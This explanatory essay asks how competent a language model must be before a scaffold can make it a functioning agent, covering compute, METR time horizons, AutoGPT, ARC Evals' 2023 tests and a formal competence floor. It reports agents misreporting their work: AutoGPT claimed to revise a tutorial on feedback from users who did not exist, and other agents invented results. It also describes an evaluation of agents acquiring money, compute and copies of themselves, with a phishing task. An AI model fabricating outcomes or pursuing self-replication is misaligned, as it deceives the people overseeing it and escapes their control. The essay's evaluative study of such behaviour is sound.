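# How capable a language model must be before a scaffold can turn it into a working agent

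## Language models, scaffolds and the idea of a competence floor

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it answers one request and stops. An AI agent is a language model run inside a second, ordinary program called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. The scaffold passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is done or the budget runs out. AutoGPT, the best-known scaffold of 2023, mostly failed at the tasks people gave it, while agents built on later models finish work that takes skilled people hours. How capable must a model be before a scaffold can turn it into a working agent, and is there a level below which no scaffold is enough?

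### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities are its parameters, and a current model has billions or more. Developers set them in pre-training, during which an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that follows in existing text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

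A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so its information about the task at hand comes from the text in its context window. The window is the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a window of 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, for most of the models they trained for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2026 have a window of a million tokens.

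A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well produce more questions, because internet text includes lists of questions. Post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions and uses tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a fairly typical recipe. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist from the same base model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist first learned from good examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' outputs. These steps need not make the model bigger, so two models with the same size and pre-training can differ a good deal in how well they work inside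 a scaffold.

### One pass through the agent loop

Suppose a software project has a function that averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by their count. A test that expects 0 for an empty list fails, so the user types "fix the failing test" into a coding agent. The agent then follows the pattern that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

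The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a description of each tool (say, one that runs shell commands), a few facts such as the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this example, the model returns a call to run the test suite. The model has only produced text, which the scaffold recognises as a command and executes. The output reports a division by zero on line 12 of a certain file, and the scaffold appends both the call and the output to the prompt.

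After this first step, the next prompt is the old prompt with two more items at the end, and the model processes all of it from the beginning. The second step might print the file, the third might add a line that returns 0 for an empty list, and the fourth might run the tests again. If they pass, the model next outputs a message that the bug is fixed. The message contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

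The model carries nothing over from one call to the next except what the scaffold puts back in the prompt. If the third step edits the wrong file, the record of that edit stays in the prompt and influences every later step. The prompt also grows with each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, and the hundred prompts total about five million. Providers reduce the computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged part of the prompt, but the context window still fills up. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the history with a much shorter version once it passes a set length. The model loses any detail the shorter version omits, unless a later tool call retrieves it.

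A programmer could have handled the same bug with a fixed script that runs the tests, shows the model the error, asks for a patch and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a "workflow", because code written in advance fixes the order of steps, and uses "agent" for systems in which the model's output determines what happens next. The distinction is not always clear in practice, but it is useful here because in a workflow the model does not have to plan, and planning may be the ability a weak model lacks.

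Scaffolds vary greatly in size. The small scaffold mini-swe-agent has a core loop of about 100 lines of code (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). It gives the model one tool, the command line, and extracts commands from the text of the model's reply. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, uses this scaffold when comparing models on equal terms. Larger scaffolds add document search, or make several attempts at a problem and review the results.

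### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter is multiplied by one number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training requires two further calculations of the same size for each layer, one to find the adjustment to the layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the layer before. These add four operations, for a total of six per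 parameter per token. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the window. The omission is small for short texts, but for a large model attention takes as much computation as everything else once the training texts reach roughly 64,000 tokens.

Many current models need a correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, accordingly counts only the active parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives

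$$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give $3.2 \times 10^{26}$, about 33 times too much. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, the figure is $2.5 \times 10^{24}$.

These figures cover only pre-training. Epoch AI records post-training compute in a separate column where it can. When a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count, Epoch AI can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the days they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved, usually 30 to 50%.

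Training compute depends on both the size of a model and the amount of data it is trained on, and a developer can trade one against the other, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. A model of 10 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes as much compute to train as one of 20 billion trained on 10 trillion. Compute is related to competence but does not measure it directly. Kaplan and colleagues found that the error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. Regularities like this lead people to treat compute as a stand-in for ability, but this one describes only next-token prediction, and the curve does not show how an 11% improvement would affect a task of two hundred steps.

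### Time horizon

Comparing agents requires a scale for how hard a task is. The most widely used one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it expresses difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete the task. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

They put together about 170 tasks, nearly all to do with software. The easiest take seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much.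 For 21 tasks the researchers had to rely on estimates. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds on a task of human length $t$, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$ as $h\,(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if $\beta$ is 1, or one hour if $\beta$ is 2.

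According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, and a week of unsuccessful work does not raise an agent's time horizon. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

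The horizon measures a model and its scaffold together. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, picks one, and runs the main test with limits on tokens and time. A different scaffold or higher limits could give the same model a different horizon.

The time horizon is also a rough measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours (METR, 2026). The measure also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the horizon scale is closer to the contractors' times. Equal multiples of human time are also not equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more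 flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

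### The question

If an agent can do a task that takes an expert an hour, replacing its model with weaker and weaker ones will eventually make it fail. A better scaffold might always be able to make it succeed again, or there might be a competence floor, a level of base competence below which no scaffold of practical cost will help. Base competence is what the model can do in a single call, without a scaffold.

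Without experiments, one can plausibly argue either way about whether a scaffold can make up for a weak model. In a plain agent loop, the model makes every choice about what to do next, and calling a weak model two hundred times does not obviously improve its choices. But a scaffold can run tests, keep notes, discard bad attempts and split the work into smaller pieces, all of which a better model would have done for itself.

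The answer matters to people who want to permit AI tools but prevent autonomous agents. Some propose a compute cap, a legal limit on the compute used to train any one model. Training compute is an attractive target for regulation because developers can calculate it before training starts, and large training runs need a great deal of specialised hardware. Scaffolds are harder to regulate, since anyone with access to a model can write one in a hundred lines of code after the model is released. A cap therefore has to keep the model's base competence low enough that no scaffold can turn it into a capable agent, but still high enough for good translation and question-answering. This is possible only if there is a competence floor for agents and it is higher than the competence that useful tools require. Even then, a cap that was low enough when legislators wrote it may not stay low enough if better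 data or more post-training produces more competence from the same amount of compute.

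## The agent loops of 2023 and the agents that came later

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks people were running it in loops. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on 30 March. BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, is a venture capitalist rather than a software developer. Kahn reports that Nakajima set out to build a company that GPT-4 would run by itself, and realised only afterwards that the code worked better as a general task-runner (*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, 2023).

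BabyAGI is the simpler program. The user supplies an objective and one initial task, and the scaffold then cycles through three prompts, for execution, creation and prioritisation. My Weird Prompts' *The Agentic Stone Age* describes these as three agents. In each cycle, the model carries out the task at the top of a list, uses the result to propose new tasks that would serve the objective, and reorders the list. In Nakajima's original version, carrying out a task only meant writing text about it, but other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet.

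The context windows of the time were too small to hold a long history, so these scaffolds kept their memory in a vector database. The scaffold converted each result into a list of numbers that represented its meaning, and later fetched the stored results whose numbers were closest to those of the current task. This found text on a similar subject but did not provide a record of what the agent had already done.

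AutoGPT has more tools. It can search the web, write files, run code and start sub-agents. The user gives the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. At each step the model writes its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work, followed by a command. The user approves commands one at a time by default, but can approve the next hundred at once.

Avram Piltch tried both programs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that April for his Tom's Hardware article *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*. In the most successful session, AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for a made-up web design firm. But the home page advertised a team of experienced developers that Piltch had never mentioned, and the privacy policy listed personal data the firm might collect, although he had specified that it collected none.

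In another session, AutoGPT drafted a Windows tutorial, and the model then proposed testing it on a group of users. About ten seconds later it reported refining the tutorial in response to their feedback, although there were no users. Piltch asked BabyAGI for five tutorials. It repeatedly wrote the first one, replaced the whole task list, and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. A memory that retrieves by similarity may have contributed to this. BabyAGI continued until Piltch stopped it by hand.

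Every step was a paid call to OpenAI, so an agent that never finished could run up a large bill. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk these programs posed.

A person can correct or ignore a chatbot's false answer, but in a loop the scaffold puts that answer into a later prompt, and the model treats it as something that happened. Piltch blamed the language models for the original mistakes and expected agents to improve as the models did, but complained most that the scaffolds gave the agent no way to ask the user a question. A few weeks of casual testing couldn't show which problem mattered more.

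### Four agents and twelve tasks

ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran a more systematic test that year. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wanted to know how close agents were to being able to earn money, buy computing power and install copies of themselves on new machines. They picked twelve tasks that they considered easier than that. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in an image, and setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. One of the hardest was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target.

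Researchers built four agents from three models and gave each agent one attempt at each task. Human overseers overrode the models' refusals and simulated the results of risky actions, but otherwise gave almost no help.

| Agent | Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, release version | Shell commands and written reasoning | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, release version | Adds a web browser and sub-agents | 4 of 12 |
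| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4, pre-release version | As above, adjusted for a shorter context | 1 of 12 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | As GPT-4-delegate, with a reformatted prompt | 2 of 12 |

All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found an election result on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

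The agents often produced reasonable plans and got many individual steps right, but they struggled when something went wrong. For one agent, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Agents also invented results and often misread errors, for example by blaming invalid credentials when the cause was a mistake in the code. The pre-release GPT-4 agent didn't scroll far enough down the Wikipedia page to see how many people had voted in Austria's 2022 presidential election, and decided to wait until the results were out.

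An early mistake could ruin a long run. In the phishing task, GPT-4-delegate took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. It first delegated the research on the target to a sub-agent but left out that the target was at Harvard, so the sub-agent researched someone else with the same name. The later steps used that research. The run ended with the agent repeatedly clicking on the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

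Claude-assistant had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed where the scaffold was installed, then tested its work by issuing a command to stop the scaffold. The researchers had put a stand-in program on the machine, but if the real scaffold had been running there, the agent would have shut itself down.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that these results set no upper bound on what the models could do. Researchers had put little work into scaffolds by then, and the models could also be fine-tuned, or trained further, for this kind of work. They thought repetitive loops in particular might depend on small details. For instance, they ran every model at temperature 0, which means always picking the most probable next token. If a command fails and the next prompt looks much like the last one, the most probable continuation may well be the same command, and a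 little randomness could be enough to break the loop.

Some readers thought the study underrated the models. One critic argued that a moderately technical person could get publicly available models to do every task except perhaps the last, which was to retrain a small model to handle longer texts. This critic had counted the dogs with ChatGPT and no scaffold, by running the script it wrote and pasting back the error messages. A commercial browser agent had also found recent hires at a company in about 20 minutes. The researchers replied that they had never claimed GPT-4 could not count dogs. In their experience, though, agents could get very close to finishing a task and then fail because of a tiny problem, and they had deliberately stopped letting people fix such problems.

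Building another agent with the same model is a better test of the criticism. In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, a programmer describes doing this with GPT-4, a command line and a Chrome browser. The new agent completed five of the nine tasks it attempted: the four that at least one of the original agents had completed, plus the Bitcoin wallet. It also found an image-recognition service that could count the dogs, but consistently misread the reply as one dog instead of three. It failed to find new employees, set up the language model, or write a working agent of its own. The programmer could edit commands before they ran, so the test was not entirely hands-off.

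So a single person with a homemade scaffold could do slightly better than the original study, which supports the warning about upper bounds. But the harder tasks remained unsolved, and the critic's successes relied either on a human to relay messages or on a product built for browsing. Those successes show that GPT-4 had many of the skills an agent needs, but not that it could function as one.

### What changed in the failures

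Two years later, Kwa and colleagues looked at how failures had changed. They drew a random sample of failed runs from two agents and assigned each run a main cause. One agent used GPT-4 1106, the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The other used o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
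| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition made up 39% of the GPT-4 failures and 6% of the o1 failures. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, even with samples this small. o1 failed most often by abandoning the task, which includes submitting an answer without checking it. Planning and reasoning errors made up similar shares of both models' failures.

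The transcripts illustrate what improved. GPT-3 could not produce a tool call in the right format even after the scaffold reminded it how. A 2024 version of GPT-4 put a stray backslash into a Python file, tried many times to fix it, and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also damaged a file through a series of bad edits, but then rewrote the whole file, which worked. The better model still made errors, but it noticed the problem and repaired it before the run was lost.

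The two agents did not face the same conditions, which limits what the table can show. It counts only failures, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it succeeded on more of the easy ones. The scaffolds also differed. GPT-4 ran in a basic one that asks for a single command and executes it. METR found that o1 struggled with tools and feedback, and gave it a different scaffold, called Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, then three candidate commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores all six twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best average. Having the model write and score six varied options could well reduce repetition by itself, so Triframe may account for some of the drop from 12 to 2.

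### Time horizons from GPT-3.5 to 2026

METR's time horizons give a longer view of the same change. The figures below are 50% horizons.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4–5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
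| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR added its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the estimate is at the limit of what the task suite could measure. The increase from five minutes to 16 hours is a factor of 192, or about seven and a half doublings in 37 months.

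A horizon of five minutes helps explain why AutoGPT looked so useless. Kwa and colleagues observe that a ten-minute task can at most be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and that the shortest tasks worth doing as projects in their own right take around an hour. Users in April 2023 were asking for whole websites and businesses. METR's logistic curve gives a rough idea of their chances. With the slope β set to 1, which is about what METR's figures for 80% success imply, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

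$$p = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. For a one-hour task, this comes to 8% for GPT-4, 39% for o1 and 65% for o3. These are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Still, an agent that fails eleven times in twelve is a toy, and one that succeeds two times in three can be worth using if someone checks the result.

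The increase from 5 minutes with GPT-4 to 39 with o1 may also have required less improvement in ability than it seems. Most of that increase lies in the range where Fithian found the difficulty curve nearly flat, so a modest gain could have been enough to bring agents through that range to the point where their output starts to have practical value.

Individual time horizons are more uncertain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the statistical model lower the recent 50% estimates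 and often raise the 80% ones.

Newer results go beyond 16 hours. On the longer tasks METR added in November 2026, agents built on models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The length of task that agents can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year.

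The agents did much worse on tasks in the same update that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Agents also look weaker on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI tried six current models on real tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of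 an employee. METR's figures, then, describe well-specified tasks with a clear test of success. Even on messier work, today's agents are far more capable than the BabyAGI that could not get to the second item on its list.

### Several things changed at once

Model size, post-training, context windows and scaffolds all changed between 2023 and 2026, and the history does not separate their effects. GPT-4 may not have been competent enough to be an agent, and later models may be, but the history is not enough to establish this.

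Training compute for leading language models doubled every six to ten months during the years Kwa and colleagues studied. Context windows grew from about 6,000 words for the pre-release GPT-4 agent to a million tokens for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-4-simple dropped its earliest actions from the prompt when it ran out of room, and an agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt is likely to repeat it. Scaffolds also improved, and METR now tries commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex among them. METR's trend was not meant to isolate the effect of scaffolds, but controlled comparisons can do so by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

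One popular explanation is that post-training on multi-step tasks made most of the difference. Timothy B. Lee argued for it in *How a big shift in training LLMs led to a capability explosion* (2025). A model that has only learned to imitate text does well in situations like those in its training data, but a mistake puts it in a less familiar situation, where another mistake is more likely, so errors accumulate. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including those that go wrong, so it gets practice at recovering. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly observed that models trained on automatically checkable problems learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work something out.

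The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having improved agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, around when the first reasoning models came out. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold per year before 2024 and tenfold per year since, and attributes the change to growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures do not yet show this. Agents have also improved most on tasks where software can check the answer, which is where reinforcement learning works best. But these tasks are also the easiest to measure, and other changes from the same period could explain the timing.

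One comparison in the 2023 study is closer to an experiment, because the two agents had nearly the same scaffold. GPT-4-early-delegate used GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful, and GPT-4-delegate used the fine-tuned version. The agent with the fine-tuned version completed four tasks and the other completed one. Kinniment and colleagues took this as a possible sign that cheap extra training could improve agents even when the training had nothing to do with agent work. But each agent had only one attempt per task, and the earlier version had a shorter context window.

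Even if post-training was decisive, the base model may have needed to be competent first. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training, notes that researchers had tried the main ideas behind reinforcement learning for reasoning before o1 made them mainstream. It suggests that the method became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards, because "a capability floor was needed". A model that almost never solves a problem gives the algorithm almost no successes to reward. On this account, the training recipe of 2026 would not have turned GPT-3.5 into a good agent, while GPT-4 without that recipe fell short of what it could have done. It would then be hard to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its later training. The floor seen in 2024 might also be lower for a small model that learns from a larger model's successful runs.

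## What counts as a functioning agent, and what a floor would be

Finding the weakest model that can work as an agent requires a way to tell whether a given model and scaffold do. Published definitions of "agent" are of limited help because most describe how a system is built rather than how well it performs.

### Published definitions

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a thermostat would qualify. Definitions written for language models are narrower. After collecting 211 suggestions from Twitter users, Willison settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the field still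 has no standard definition, and that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions, including one by Shavit and colleagues (2023) that comes closer than most to a standard of performance.

AutoGPT, which acted in a loop but rarely finished anything, shows how much each definition demands.

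| Definition | What makes something an agent | Does the AutoGPT of 2023 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | It perceives its environment and acts on it | Yes |
| Willison | It runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal | Yes |
| Anthropic | The model directs its own process and use of tools | Yes |
| OpenAI | It accomplishes tasks for the user independently | Only when it finishes one |
| Shavit and colleagues | Its actions consistently advance goals over a long period, and nobody specified them in advance | No |

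Kasirzadeh and Gabriel extract four properties from the definitions they compare: autonomy, power to affect the environment, complexity of goals, and generality. They grade each property on a scale, and Kapoor and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. Grades are useful for comparing products, but finding a floor requires a threshold for what counts as a functioning agent. That threshold could be defined by a required success rate and a budget, but none of these definitions includes either.

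### The conditions, one by one

For this question, a functioning agent can be defined as a model and scaffold that together complete indivisible multi-step tasks at a stated success rate, within a stated budget, and without step-by-step human help.

In an indivisible task, later steps depend on what earlier ones changed and revealed. This requirement excludes large collections of small jobs, such as METR's thousand one-hour mathematics problems or a search for a few facts in ten million words of text. A scaffold can send each problem or page to a fresh model call, and a wrong answer to one problem doesn't affect the other 999, so the whole collection tests no more than an hour's worth of competence. METR rules out only tasks that anyone could trivially split. If an ingenious scaffold can divide a task that looked indivisible, the scaffold deserves the credit and the task should stay in the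 test.

The model must also choose the actions, which excludes a script in which a programmer has made every decision and the model only fills in blanks. Russell and Norvig observed that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions, a point that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) takes up.

Human help can hide a lack of competence even more thoroughly than a script can. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. An agent still counts as functioning if it receives clear instructions at the start or asks what the user wants, but not if it depends on someone to watch each step and point out its mistakes.

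Two more conditions often appear in descriptions of agents. One is keeping the goal across many steps, which is part of what Lassiter and Bent call temporal coherence. BabyAGI failed to do this when it kept returning to its first tutorial. The other is recovering from errors, which Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* lists together with persistence toward the goal. Neither condition needs a separate score if the tasks are long enough and enough goes wrong in them. Things have to go wrong because a recorded sequence of mouse clicks would pass a task where nothing unexpected happens.

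A floor has to specify a success rate because the capability needed depends on it, and very high rates are hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A benchmark also has to count only genuine successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two requirements: completing the task must take the ability in question, and a passing score must mean that the agent completed the task. Kapoor and colleagues found two published agents whose evaluation code marked some wrong results as correct.

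Budgets matter because the same result can cost far more in one scaffold than in another. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters completed a software task under every scaffold tested, but the most expensive scaffold cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. For a user who could spend only ten times the cost of the cheapest run, the model would have worked in some scaffolds but not in others.

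### The floor

A competence floor is relative to four things: a set of tasks $T$, a class of scaffolds $S$, a success rate $s$ and a budget $B$. Write $q(m)$ for the base competence of model $m$, and $P_{T,B}(m,\sigma)$ for the fraction of tasks in $T$ that the model completes with scaffold $\sigma$ within the budget. The floor is then

$$F(T,S,s,B) = \min\{\,q(m) : P_{T,B}(m,\sigma) \ge s \ \text{ for some } \sigma \in S\,\}$$

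The floor is the lowest base competence at which at least one scaffold in the class reaches the required success rate on those tasks within that budget.

Adding scaffolds to $S$ can lower the floor but cannot raise it, because every scaffold that worked before is still available. The same is true of a larger budget, since an agent need not use all of it. Raising the required success rate cannot lower the floor.

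An experiment in *ReCreate* (2026) shows how much can depend on $S$ and $B$. It compares five scaffolds that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, or 49%. Together, the five solved 184, or 61%, but only 52 issues were solved by all five. If the required rate is 50%, GPT-4o falls short in all five scaffolds. A sixth scaffold that ran the other five and picked the right result each time would reach 61%, but it would cost about as much as all five together and would need some way to recognise a correct solution.

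A single success shows that the floor is no higher than the model that achieved it. Failures are much weaker evidence, because they cover only the scaffolds that someone has tried. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when the scaffold kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

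The gap persisted with a stronger model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between calls, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The better result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. With $s$ set at 90%, someone who had tried only the standard scaffold would have placed GPT-6 Astra below the floor.

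The claim that no scaffold can work is much stronger than the claim that none tried so far works, because it needs an argument that covers scaffolds nobody has written. Such arguments exist for extreme cases. For example, a model whose output never depends on its input cannot respond to anything it finds, whatever scaffold surrounds it. For ordinary weak models, the best available evidence is a wide and varied search that finds no working scaffold. Models may make such searches easier. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), leading models wrote complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revised them twice. Scores across the 27 resulting series ranged from zero to nearly perfect. The models also differed, so the scaffolds may not account for the whole range.

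*Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes the reverse approach, which is to fix the tasks, model and success rate and look for the simplest scaffold that suffices. It leaves the measurement to future work. Its example of a simple scaffold is mini-swe-agent, which solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with a leading model. This shows that a strong model needs very little scaffold for this kind of work, but not whether a more extensive scaffold could make a weak model succeed.

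### Four hard cases

A scaffold can score well on a benchmark if it already contains the solutions. Kapoor and colleagues note that a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Some real agents have had partial solutions built in. STeP, once the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, relied on policies its developers had written for those particular tasks. To open a user's profile, for example, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address.

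Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. They had strong models build scaffolds to help the weaker GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what story characters believe or want. The builders saw 5% of the questions with their answers. One scaffold, built by Claude Opus 4.7, answered almost every question with ordinary code and rules and scored 88%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4-mini on its own. Since this scaffold hardly relied on GPT-5.4-mini, it would have scored about the same with a far worse model.

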